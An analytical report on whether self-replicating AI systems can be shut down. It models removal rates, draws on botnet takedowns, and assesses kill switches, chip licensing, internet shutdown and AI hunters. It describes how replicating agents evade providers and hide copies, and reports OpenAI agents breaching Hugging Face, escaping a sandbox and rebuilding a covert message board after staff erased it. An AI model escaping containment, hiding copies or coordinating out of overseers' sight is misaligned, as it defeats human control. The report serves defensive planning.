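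The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged such techniques immature. That was still a fair description when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) set out what remained unsolved. A forecaster should assume that a capable team can remove the refusals from any model published in the near future.

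### The case for open release

Open-weight models have advantages, some of which help with safety. After the July attack, Hugging Face tried to analyse the breach with leading closed American models, but their safeguards did not distinguish a victim's questions from an attacker's and blocked the work. SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack* reports that the company instead used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse and contain the attack.

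Open weights also benefit researchers. Thinking Machines points out that the weakness of refusals became clear only because outsiders could study the weights directly. Anyone can check an open-weight model for bias or hidden flaws, adapt it to a language that large companies neglect, or run it on site when confidential data must not leave the building. Open-weight models are also cheap. SAN reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase use Chinese ones that cost 60% to 90% less than American alternatives.

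Permanence is one reason businesses build on open-weight models, since the developer can't change the model or take it away. The shutdown of Fable 5 showed the risk of depending on a model that can be withdrawn, and South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* describes the resulting concern about relying on American AI services. A release can't give this permanence to hospitals and small companies without also giving it to criminals.

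*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would therefore allow open weights in general and withhold only those of the most capable systems. Most of the benefits would remain, since translation and private document analysis rarely need frontier hacking ability. Defenders would lose the most, because their work needs the same skills as an attack. Closed developers could make up for this by giving verified defenders less restricted access, but the developers would then decide who counts as a defender.

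### Whether a surviving model stays dangerous

Even if nobody can recall a model, it might not matter much for long, because defenders fix the flaws it can exploit and newer models overtake it. A July 2026 article in Lawfare takes this view. It calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors unwinnable and urges governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run something like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It argues that governments should focus more on strengthening cybersecurity and less on guardrails and export bans.

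AISI replies that publishing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse. Newer models don't remove an old one's abilities. People who wanted better pictures had a reason to stop using Stable Diffusion 1.5, but an attacker only needs a model good enough for the target.

Which side is right depends largely on how many targets ever become safe. Suppose that a fraction *u* of vulnerable devices never get a fix, and that half of the remaining vulnerable ones get one every six months. After *t* months, the share still vulnerable is

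*u* + (1 − *u*) × 0.5<sup>*t*/6</sup>.

If every device eventually gets a fix, about 6% are still vulnerable after two years, and the old model has lost most of its value to an attacker. If 20% of devices never get one, 25% are still vulnerable after two years, and the share never falls below 20%. Well-run companies are close to the first case, while cheap TV boxes and home routers are much closer to the second. In biology, there may be nothing equivalent to a software update.

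An old model can also become more dangerous if somebody connects it to a better agent program, as the Toronto team's results suggest. And if computing power per dollar keeps doubling every two years, the cost of running Kimi K3 will fall from $36 an hour to $18 by late 2028, so more people will be able to run it even if the developer has stopped supporting it.

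## What makes a self-replicating system possible to shut down

Nobody can recall the weights of a published model, but a self-replicating system also needs computers to run them, a network connection, and sometimes money or an account with an AI company. Whether anyone can shut it down depends on who controls these resources and how easily the system could replace them.

### Five kinds of dependence

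The speeds in this table are rough judgements, based partly on past operations against botnets.

| Where the system runs | Who can stop it | How fast | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its developer's data centre | The developer | Minutes to hours after the decision | Any copies that had already got out |
| On a commercial provider's model | The provider, or whoever hosts the agent's files | Hours to days after somebody identifies it | The agent's text files, which work with other models |
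| On rented cloud machines | The cloud company | Hours to days for each company | Copies and backups at other companies |
| On hijacked devices | Owners, internet providers, manufacturers | Weeks to years | Devices that nobody cleans or repairs |
| On the machines of willing people | Those people, or the police and courts | Months, if ever | Private copies |

A system that needs several things at once is easier to stop, because losing any one of them stops it. An agent that runs on a rented server and sends its requests to a commercial model will stop if either the cloud company or the AI company cuts it off. If it can switch between suppliers, all of them have to cut it off, preferably at about the same time.

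A system confined to its developer's data centre can't switch to machines elsewhere, so the developer can shut it down by turning off the machines it owns or rents. The delay comes from noticing the problem. OpenAI, for example, took nine days to link its own agents to the Hugging Face breach.

### Agents that copy their instructions and memory

An agent that relies on a provider's model can replicate without copying any weights. *Personality self-replicators* estimates that the files that make an OpenClaw agent distinctive total about 50 kilobytes. These files hold the agent's instructions and personality, and the agent may add a history and a to-do list. Anyone can download the rest of the software for free. Even a megabyte of such files takes about a second to upload on a slow home connection, while the 119-gigabyte model in Palisade's tests would take more than a day.

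In the essay's harmless example, a user tells an agent to copy itself to a cloud company's server. Overnight, the agent uses the user's account to create a server, installs the OpenClaw software, copies its files across and starts the new agent. This becomes a problem if nobody is supervising the copies, or if they start running scams to pay for themselves.

Such agents could spread much faster than a system that carries a model, but they have more points of failure. The essay lists four ways to shut them down:

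- Hosting companies can turn off the servers. This works well with ordinary hosts, but less well if the agent hides its location or runs on a distributed network.
- AI companies can block the requests. The agent may then switch to another provider or disguise its requests.
- Payment companies can cut off its money. Credit cards are fairly easy to stop. Cryptocurrency may not be, and some hosts offer free servers.
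- Defenders can exploit flaws in the agent's software. OpenClaw has had many, but its developers also fix them quickly.

A provider can stop many copies at once, but only if it can recognise them. To a hosting company, the agent looks like any other web application that calls a language model. Anthropic reported that it disrupted malicious operations on Claude in seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026, so providers find some abuse, but we can't tell from this how much they miss. If the agents used stolen logins, the account holders could also stop them by cancelling those logins.

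Suppose 95% of the copies use one provider, which blocks them all in a day, and the other 5% double every day (these figures are invented). The population falls to a twentieth of its size, then recovers in about 4.3 days (log<sub>2</sub> 20). A second provider would have to act within that time to prevent the recovery.

After a partial shutdown, the surviving agents are the ones that used a different provider or were harder to recognise, and their copies inherit the same files. *Personality self-replicators* therefore recommends acting before the agents have spread far and had time to evolve.

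The essay, from early 2026, says that only the most sophisticated models could then run agents for long periods, so few providers needed to coordinate. It predicts that open-weight models will become capable of this too. As they do, an agent blocked by every commercial provider can use a model that somebody else hosts, or run one itself. If it runs its own, it loses the advantage of being tiny, because it has to find a machine big enough for the model.

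### Rented machines, hijacked devices and willing hosts

A system on rented machines has to keep paying for them. At $2 an hour, a copy that needs one data-centre chip costs $48 a day. If the system can't pay, the cloud company will cut it off, even if the company doesn't know what it is. In its 2025 tests, UK AISI found that models were much better at obtaining rented computing than at keeping their access to it, though models have improved a great deal since.

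Experienced criminals also have trouble finding hosts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in January that people involved with the Kimwolf botnet were complaining that they couldn't find reliable "bulletproof" hosts, which ignore complaints and legal demands. A replicator that rented its machines would face the same difficulty once hosts knew what to look for.

A self-replicating system needs no money to run on hijacked devices, and the owners mostly don't know their devices have been taken over. Guan and colleagues point out that the refusals and usage limits of commercial AI services don't apply to a worm running an open-weight model on hijacked machines. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), such a worm might keep running after defenders removed the original attacker or the first server. Defenders could still stop its spread by separating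 parts of a network, cancelling stolen logins, isolating infected machines and fixing the flaws it exploits. These measures work well in a company with an IT department, but a household usually has nobody to carry them out.

People who willingly host a self-replicating system are the hardest to deal with because they can undo everyone else's efforts to shut it down. *Personality self-replicators* predicts that some people will help out of ideology, for money, or because an agent persuades them. It mentions that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, failed to dissuade one developer who wanted to release self-replicating agents. It also describes Moltbunker, a project that claimed to offer agents an encrypted network on which they could copy themselves without a gatekeeper. According to the essay, Moltbunker was probably a cryptocurrency scam, but somebody could plausibly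 build a working version within a year.

Human helpers can also do things an agent can't, such as pass a bank's identity check. To stop them, police in every country where they live would have to find them and show that they had broken a law.

### When a population of copies shrinks

Defenders don't have to find every copy at once. They have to eliminate copies faster than the system makes new ones. Let *b* be the growth rate, the number of new copies that each existing copy makes per day, and *d* the removal rate, the rate per day at which defenders eliminate existing copies. If both are constant, a population that starts at *N*<sub>0</sub> has the following size after *t* days:

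*N*(*t*) = *N*<sub>0</sub> e<sup>(*b* − *d*)*t*</sup>

The population shrinks only if *d* is greater than *b*. With no removal, a population that doubles every five days has a growth rate of

*b* = ln 2 / 5 ≈ 0.139 per day.

Suppose that defenders achieve a removal rate of 0.30 per day, which by itself would eliminate about 26% of the copies each day. The exponent is then 0.139 − 0.30 = −0.161. Starting from 133,000 copies, Anthropic's estimate for a botnet of TV boxes, the population falls to one after

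*t* = ln 133,000 / 0.161 ≈ 73 days.

Each time the system doubles in size before defenders begin, the decline takes only ln 2 / 0.161, or about 4.3 days, longer. But the number of devices to be cleaned also doubles, as does the harm the copies can do in the meantime.

Copies that defenders can't see are a much bigger problem. If 1% of the 133,000 stay hidden and keep doubling every five days, those 1,330 copies restore the original number in

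*t* = ln 100 / 0.139 ≈ 33 days.

The operation would look like a success for the first two weeks. The total number of copies would fall until about day 16, when some 22,000 would be left and the number of visible copies would be down by 92%. By then, more than half of the remaining copies would be hidden. Defenders who judged their progress by the visible copies would learn of the failure only when the hidden ones did something noticeable.

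An observed doubling time already reflects any removal under way. If a population doubles every five days while some copies are being removed, *b* − *d* is 0.139 per day, so defenders would have to add more than 0.139 to the existing removal rate to make the population shrink.

### What the equation leaves out

A real system runs out of suitable devices, but the equation doesn't account for this limit. If there is room for *K* copies, a simple correction is to multiply the growth rate by 1 − *N*/*K*. This changes the example only slightly: if 133,000 copies fill every available device at the start, the decline takes 69 days instead of 73, because the copies have few places to spread at first.

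The limit matters more when removal is too slow. Suppose that *d* is 0.10, below the growth rate of 0.139, and that a cleaned device can catch the infection again. The population then settles at

*K*(1 − *d*/*b*) = 133,000 × (1 − 0.10/0.139) ≈ 37,000.

Defenders would have reduced the outbreak by 72% but would have to keep cleaning devices to hold it there. If they also patched each device they cleaned so that it couldn't be reinfected, *K* would shrink and the outbreak would eventually end. *K* would rise again if the system learned to exploit another flaw.

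Chance also matters while there are few copies. At the same rates, the chance that a single copy and all its descendants die out is *d*/*b*, or 72%, even though the population grows on average. For ten copies, it is 0.72<sup>10</sup>, or about 4%. An outbreak caught in its first days may therefore be stopped by a removal rate that would be far too low a month later.

The removal rate is also unlikely to stay constant. It starts near zero, because nobody knows about the system, and rises as defenders learn to recognise it. It may fall again if the system adapts, if defenders have more cases than they can handle, or if the only infected devices left are the hardest to clear.

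### What happened to real botnets

Botnets are the closest precedent for an AI system on hijacked devices. Defenders usually attack a botnet's command channel, through which its operator sends orders. Cleaning the infected devices is a separate task and generally much slower.

Shutting down a self-replicating system can be slow, as it was with Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes how infected Windows machines tried 250 new web addresses a day, any of which the attackers could register to send orders. Microsoft, security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage web addresses formed a working group to block or register them all first. The attackers got through twice in March 2009 and gave part of the botnet an update that tried 50,000 addresses a day. The group still cut most of the botnet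 off from the attackers, who eventually abandoned it.

Nearly a million machines were still infected with the Conficker worm six years later, although Microsoft had issued a fix for the original flaw before the worm appeared. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by only 37% a year. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect from the national centres that several countries had set up to help people clean their computers. Some internet providers may have decided that a botnet nobody controlled wasn't worth cleaning up.

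Results for Mirai are more hopeful. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) followed 220 customers of a European internet provider who had infected devices. The provider quarantined some customers' connections, limiting them to 41 approved websites and showing them a page that explained how to remove the infection. Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined infections were gone. Among customers who weren't notified, 58% to 74% of infections also disappeared, probably because Mirai doesn't survive a restart. Sending only an email made no measurable difference.

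The quarantine worked even though many customers misunderstood what to do. Some ran antivirus software on a PC to clean an infected camera. Only 5% of the customers who removed the infection were reinfected in the next five months, though vulnerable devices in the researchers' laboratory were infected within minutes. Çetin and colleagues could not explain the difference.

When defenders cut off a botnet's operators without cleaning the infected devices, someone else can take over the devices. In 2025, American authorities dismantled a network and charged an Oregon man, leaving up to 95,000 infected devices without an operator. Jacobs (2025), in *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks*, reports that rival criminals raced to seize them. A botnet called Aisuru took more than a quarter of them and later launched some of the largest attacks on record.

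Operators can also rebuild after a takedown. According to *Personality self-replicators*, police forces from eight countries seized the Emotet botnet's servers and made arrests in 2021, but within a year it was spreading again. Kimwolf, an offshoot of Aisuru, recovered even faster. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 reports that takedowns disrupted it twice in December 2025. By 3 February 2026 a new version was circulating, with backup command channels that its developers had added in response to the takedowns.

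Public disclosure of the flaw that Kimwolf exploited slowed its spread somewhat, according to Krebs on Security (2026), but other botnets copied the method and competed for the same devices. On 19 March, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. In *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the U.S. Justice Department lists seized web addresses and servers and thanks more than 20 companies and organisations. A Canadian man accused of running Kimwolf was arrested in May. In August, CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reported that a new version was running. It looks up its orders through a blockchain directory, so no company can cancel the address. It is unclear whether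 the original developers or somebody else made this version.

Two other cases suggest how much it matters for a takedown to reach every part of a botnet. A takedown in early 2024 hit one part of the KV botnet, but another part, JDY, kept going and had over 1,500 devices in June 2026 (Paganini, 2026, *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks*). In May 2026, the security company CrowdStrike and its partners simultaneously cut all four command channels of Glassworm, a botnet aimed at software developers (CrowdStrike, 2026, *Disrupting Glassworm*).

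### A botnet with no centre

Anthropic's researchers, quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, said that a replicator would be hard to shut down because "there's no centralized point to shut off". The Sality botnet had no central point either. Its infected machines passed orders directly to one another. It lasted from 2003 until 31 August 2026, and CyberScoop reports that it infected more than 11 million devices in that time.

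CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the company and its partners finally broke up the network of infected machines. Each infected machine kept a list of others to contact and checked every 40 minutes that they were still there. It accepted any machine that answered correctly, without proof of identity. The defenders joined the network and replaced the infected machines on these lists with their own. The infected machines were then in contact only with the defenders, who could also count them.

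This worked because Sality's operator had no practical way to change how the machines communicated, so a weakness from 20 years earlier remained. The malware stayed on more than 15,000 machines. The U.S. Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* says the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers to notify the owners. Sality was slow but not impossible to defeat because it had no centre, and a system that could redesign its own communications would be harder to defeat.

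### Applying the botnet rates

Rates from the measured cleanups can replace the assumed removal rate of 0.30. If 92% of infections disappear in 14 days at a constant rate, then *d* = −ln 0.08 / 14, or about 0.18 per day. The best result without notification was 74% over the same period, which gives 0.096 per day. The table applies these rates to the 133,000 copies, which would double every five days without removal, and ignores the limit on devices.

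| Basis for the removal rate | Rate per day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker, median country | 0.0013 | Doubles about every 5 days |
| Mirai without notification | 0.096 | Doubles about every 16 days |
| Mirai with quarantine | 0.18 | Falls to one copy in about 9 months |
| Assumed in the example | 0.30 | Falls to one copy in 73 days |

Quarantine at a rate of 0.18 per day shrinks a self-replicating system only if the system takes longer than 3.8 days to double. In rough calculations from Anthropic's set-up times, the larger model doubled every 8.6 days and the smaller one every 1.9 to 3.1, so quarantine at this rate would outpace the larger model but not the smaller one. Those doubling times leave out the time needed to find new devices, which would slow the spread and help defenders.

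The quarantine rate also describes only the infections the provider knew about. On a typical day, the list of infected customers it received contained about a tenth of the infected machines that the researchers could detect by other means. If quarantine reached that tenth and the other machines recovered at 0.096 per day, the overall rate would be about 0.10, which is too low. When the quarantine system was full, as it soon would be in a large outbreak, the provider sometimes sent only an email, the method that had no measurable effect.

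On the other hand, quarantine immediately stops a device from spreading the infection, even before the customer removes the malware. For a replicator, the effective removal rate could therefore be higher than 0.18, at least until the provider lifts the quarantine, which the European provider did automatically after 30 days.

### What carries over to AI systems

The devices would be the same, and having a language model in the malware would not make their owners easier to reach. Internet providers would still have little incentive to spend money on customers whose devices seem to work. Rival systems or ordinary criminals could take over devices that defenders had only disconnected from a replicator.

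Jurisdiction would be as much of an obstacle. Researchers traced the servers directing the new Kimwolf to Russia, where the countries behind the March operation can't simply seize them. A replicator spread over household devices would be in dozens of countries from early on, and copies in the country that did least to remove them could keep reinfecting devices in the others.

Cutting the command channel would do much less against a self-replicating AI system than against a botnet. Machines infected with Conficker or Sality became nearly harmless when nobody could send them orders, but isolated copies of the AI system could keep operating without orders. Arrests would not help unless a person was still directing the system or paying for it.

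Self-replicating systems that run on today's models still depend partly on central machines that defenders could target. Tom's Hardware reports that in Anthropic's October test, no other open-weight model could complete the copying sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. If defenders found and shut down the powerful servers that GLM-5.2 needs, the small models already installed on other devices would probably stop spreading. The Toronto worm had a similar weakness, because its copies on weak machines relied on the models on machines with graphics chips. Defenders will lose this advantage once a small model can manage the sequence by itself.

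Splitting a model among many devices gives defenders another advantage. A copy that needs all 15 of its boxes stops when it loses any one of them, so its removal rate is 15 times that of a single device. At Mirai's removal rate without notification, a copy would lose a box every 17 hours on average. The larger model in Anthropic's experiments took at least 71 hours to get running, so most copies would break down before reproducing. To avoid this, the system would need spare boxes and a way to replace lost ones while it ran. The true loss rate could be much lower than Mirai's, since a replicator could save its files to survive a restart.

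A system is harder to shut down if it can adapt. Human developers had to write the new version of Kimwolf that appeared within about two months of the December takedowns. An AI system might find its own way round a blocked address or a repaired flaw, and could do so on many devices at once. Bailey told Engadget that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to change its behaviour the way some existing malware does, which Anthropic didn't attempt. Retraining may not be necessary, because an agent can rewrite its instructions and programs without it. But no experiment has tested whether an agent could do this well enough to escape a determined defender.

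### The properties that favour shutdown

Dependence on a few providers is the most useful property for a shutdown, because those companies can remove most copies within days. This dependence matters most for agents that copy only their instructions. It weakens with each improvement in open-weight models, since such agents can run on those models instead.

A large model is easier to shut down because fewer machines can hold a copy. A system that needs a terabyte of storage and a rack of expensive chips has to run in data centres, where somebody pays the bills and monitors the equipment. But developers keep fitting the same ability into smaller models, so a shutdown plan that relies on size needs regular review.

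Detectable traffic raises the removal rate and reduces the share of copies that stay hidden. In the example with 133,000 copies, cutting the hidden share from 1% to 0.1% would lengthen the recovery from 33 days to 50. The population would still recover, so defenders need a way to find the last copies as well as a fast way to remove the obvious ones.

Patching a host has a lasting benefit, because a repaired device doesn't need cleaning again. Manufacturers can also make new devices safer. The UK already bans default passwords on connected devices, a rule Anthropic cites as a model. Such rules don't protect devices already in people's homes.

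The absence of human helpers is the hardest property to verify, since one person with a saved copy can restart the system. The harm from a restart depends on the removal rate. At Mirai's quarantine rate of 0.18 per day and a growth rate of 0.139 per day, each new release leads to about four copies in total before it dies out. Someone releasing one copy a day would keep only about 24 running on average. If the removal rate then fell below 0.139 because providers had stopped paying for quarantine, the next release could grow into a full outbreak.

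## Emergency measures against a system that has spread widely

If defenders can't remove copies faster than a self-replicating system makes them, they can try to cut off resources that many copies need, such as computing power, network access or electricity. The table lists the options roughly in order of reach. Broader measures affect more copies but harm more people who have nothing to do with the system.

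| Measure | Who would act | What it could stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing the model | Its developer | Copies on the developer's own machines | Lost work |
| Closing accounts and rented servers | AI and cloud companies | Copies that depend on those companies | Innocent customers cut off |
| Withdrawing chip licences | Whoever issues the licences | Copies on licensed chips | Other users' chips stop too if nobody can locate the copies |
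| Isolating or shutting down networks | Network operators, governments | Spread and communication, but not the copies themselves | From one office offline to a worldwide economic crisis |
| Cutting power or destroying electronics | Governments | Copies in the affected area | Failure of water, food and medical supplies |

### Pausing a model at its developer

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened its monitoring and response procedure after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated systems, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams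 to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The two half-hours add up to an hour, and in Palisade Research's tests an agent took 30 to 60 minutes to set up a copy on another machine, so a fast agent could finish one copy before the pause. A frontier model's weights would take longer to move, but the delay helps explain why OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In August 2026, people still made the decision. Automatic shutdown would remove the half-hour they take, but every false alarm would then stop somebody's work.

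OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. It covers training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and all tool use by the stronger Astra models. OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. However, the company had improved the monitoring using what it learned from that breach, so an unfamiliar kind of failure would be a harder test.

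Anthropic has concentrated on whether its monitors can detect sabotage at all, which matters because a shutdown procedure can't respond to an attack that the monitors miss. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the company tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time, 20 of them never, and the other 12 between one and nine times each, so the average detection rate was between 23% and 47%.

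OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't revealed. OpenAI added tests and monitoring before restoring limited access.

### Accounts, cloud capacity and licensed chips

Companies that use AI agents can also cut off the agents' access to other systems. Axios describes a Salesforce product, Agent Kill Switch, that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the login details the agent needs. This should work well on agents that a company has registered, but it would not stop an agent using logins stolen from somebody else.

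A more ambitious proposal would build the switch into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence. If the issuer stopped renewing licences, the chips would stop working, whatever the software on them did. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need hardening against people who try to bypass them.

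Refusing to renew chip licences would stop each chip only when its current licence expired. With 30-day licences, a chip renewed yesterday would run for another 29 days, and if the number of copies of the system doubled every five days, it could grow more than fiftyfold in that time. One-day licences would stop the chips much sooner, but a fault in the licensing service could then stop every customer's chips within a day. The issuer would also need to know which chips the system was using, or else stop all of them.

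Licensing would not affect chips already sold without the mechanism, or TV boxes and gaming computers. The think tank accepts that countries would have to coordinate to ensure that all cutting-edge chips include the mechanism. The proposal is therefore most useful against a large model that needs data-centre hardware, and only after several years of replacing old chips.

### Shutting down the internet

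*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers a rogue AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It covers only measures with global reach, such as disconnecting the internet worldwide, that the United States might take quickly and alone.

The first way to shut down the internet is to attack its routing. The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, which announce to one another the addresses they can reach. If all the largest providers withdrew these announcements at once, almost all of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and there is no official list of them. Monitoring systems on other networks would detect the change and might reverse it automatically. A capable AI might also set up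 new routes through smaller networks.

Shutting down the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, looks more feasible. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine of these organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Many computers keep local records of recent lookups, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. The larger objection is that a shutdown would stop most people from using the internet, while an AI system could store the numerical addresses and keep operating.

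The third option is to disconnect the equipment. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. But private links and satellites would still work, and disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

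Any of these measures would disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and industrial systems without deleting any copies of the AI system. Defenders would have to organise the clean-up without the internet. The effect on the AI system would depend on its design. A model split among TV boxes in 15 homes would stop as soon as the boxes lost contact with each other, whereas a copy that fits on one machine could keep running offline and reconnect when service returned.

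### Electromagnetic pulses

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna.

The amount of equipment this would destroy is very uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and data centres may have similar protection. The strongest fields also cover only about 100,000 square kilometres per detonation. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

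The electromagnetic pulses might do more damage to power grids than to the computers they were aimed at. People would lose electricity and communications, while an AI system with shielded machines or backups might recover first. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear attack and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the conditions for success are very unlikely to all be met at once. If defenders know which data centres the system is using, they can cut the power to those instead.

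### AI systems that fight other AI systems

Vermeer also considers two kinds of specialised AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them. In terms of population growth, vermin would reduce the number of places where copies can run, and hunters would raise the removal rate.

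An AI system released to hunt down a rogue one would have to break into machines and adapt as the rogue system fought back. Defenders would want a way to turn the hunter off afterwards, but the rogue system might find that switch and use it. A hunter under tight human control might be too slow to win, but one with more freedom could become a second rogue system. The hunter's main advantage is that defenders could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue system would have to scavenge for computing power.

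Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than pulses or an internet shutdown, but highly speculative. They would cause less damage if they worked as intended, but nobody has tested whether they do. The study concludes that no existing technical tool is likely to be reliable against a system that has already spread worldwide. It deliberately left out local measures, so its conclusion doesn't rule them out. Those measures could work better if governments and companies planned them together in advance.

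### Matching the response to the incident

Gruetzemacher's framework for choosing among such measures starts from five things an advanced AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electric power. Containment means cutting off enough of these to stop the system from acting freely, even if copies survive. Neutralisation means eliminating the remaining threat. It has to happen before defenders restore what they cut off, because otherwise the system can start again.

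OpenAI made this mistake in July, before the Hugging Face breach. Its agents had been exchanging notes on an improvised message board inside a software service. Staff closed one of the agents' routes, removed exposed login details and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. Tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate and built a new board.

The framework also separates accidents from adversarial incidents. In an accident, AI systems might interact too fast for people to follow, much as trading programs can cause a stock market crash. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, like the rules that halt trading or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. They act immediately, and people can reset them after dealing with the cause. An adversarial system works against the people trying to stop it, so the response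 should escalate in deliberate steps, and each step should stay in place until defenders have verified that the threat is gone.

| Class | Response to an accident | Response to an adversarial system |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious disruption of infrastructure | Automatic stops within one organisation | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | National network isolation, emergency limits on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power |
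| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns coordinated among several countries | Shutdown of power and production |

Class 2 measures could cut off water, food and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit-breakers generally don't suit this class because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

The proposed threshold for each class is an incident about as damaging as the response. That is too low when responders are unsure. Suppose that a measure costs *C*, that the incident would otherwise cause damage *D*, that there is a probability *p* that the threat is real, and that the measure would prevent a fraction *e* of the damage. The measure is worth taking only if

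*D* > *C* / (*p* × *e*).

Suppose a regional network shutdown would cost $10 billion, the threat is 50% likely to be real, and the shutdown would prevent half the damage (all invented figures). The shutdown is then worth its cost only if a real threat would cause more than $40 billion in damage without it. Waiting for more evidence would increase certainty that the threat is real, but the system would keep spreading, so a later shutdown would probably prevent a smaller share of the damage.

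Responders may also find it hard to tell which kind of incident is under way. OpenAI's agents coordinated in ways nobody had planned, which resembles an accident, but they also worked around each new barrier, as an adversary would. The framework leaves out detection and verification, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that it doesn't explain how responders would recognise the difference.

### Whether resilience can make impossible cases recoverable

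Gruetzemacher argues that better preparation could make regaining control extremely costly, rather than impossible, in some situations. These preparations would rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around. For example, robots might have hardware that requires regular cryptographic authorisation from equipment that people control. Power stations might have a physical off switch that nobody could override remotely, and restarting a station might require two people on site.

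This is convincing for individual safeguards. A system can't hack a switch that has no connection to a network, although it could still deceive or bribe the person next to it. Persuasion is less reliable than a software exploit and may expose the plan, so closing the easy routes would at least make a takeover riskier for the system. The forum essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* also points out that infrastructure that could withstand a hostile superintelligence would withstand one controlled by a criminal or a rogue state, even if its weights were public.

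The stronger claim, that preparation can make a whole scenario recoverable, requires closing every decisive route. If there are 20 routes and each safeguard independently has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. Nobody has a complete list of the routes, and Gruetzemacher expects compiling one to be a continuing task for many experts. The framework's examples also assume that systems now considered secure would withstand a superintelligence. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment its agents escaped from, but the agents still found unknown flaws in it.

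A second kind of resilience, such as food reserves and backup power, makes the emergency measures less harmful. The case for this kind is stronger because it doesn't depend on predicting what a superintelligence could do. In the example above, if preparation cut the cost of the network shutdown from $10 billion to $2 billion, the threshold would fall from $40 billion to $8 billion, and governments could justify acting much earlier. These preparations would also help in an ordinary blackout or cyberattack.

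### Exercises and the problem of attribution

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran in 2025 on a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Groups of 11 to 14 people played senior American security officials. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest.

In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had launched the attack and were spreading worldwide.

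Identifying the culprit turned out to be critical because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. A government can hardly mobilise against a country while asking for its close cooperation. If China had attacked, the players saw it as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks.

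The players looked for steps that would make sense in every case, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centres and preparing to disable dangerous robots. They didn't know which systems to unplug first or whether the government could unplug them. In one exercise, players pointed out that the AI might have compromised the communications they would need to organise a response.

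The exercise probably made attribution look easier than it would be, since the organisers revealed the culprit after a week. After the real Hugging Face breach, even OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents.

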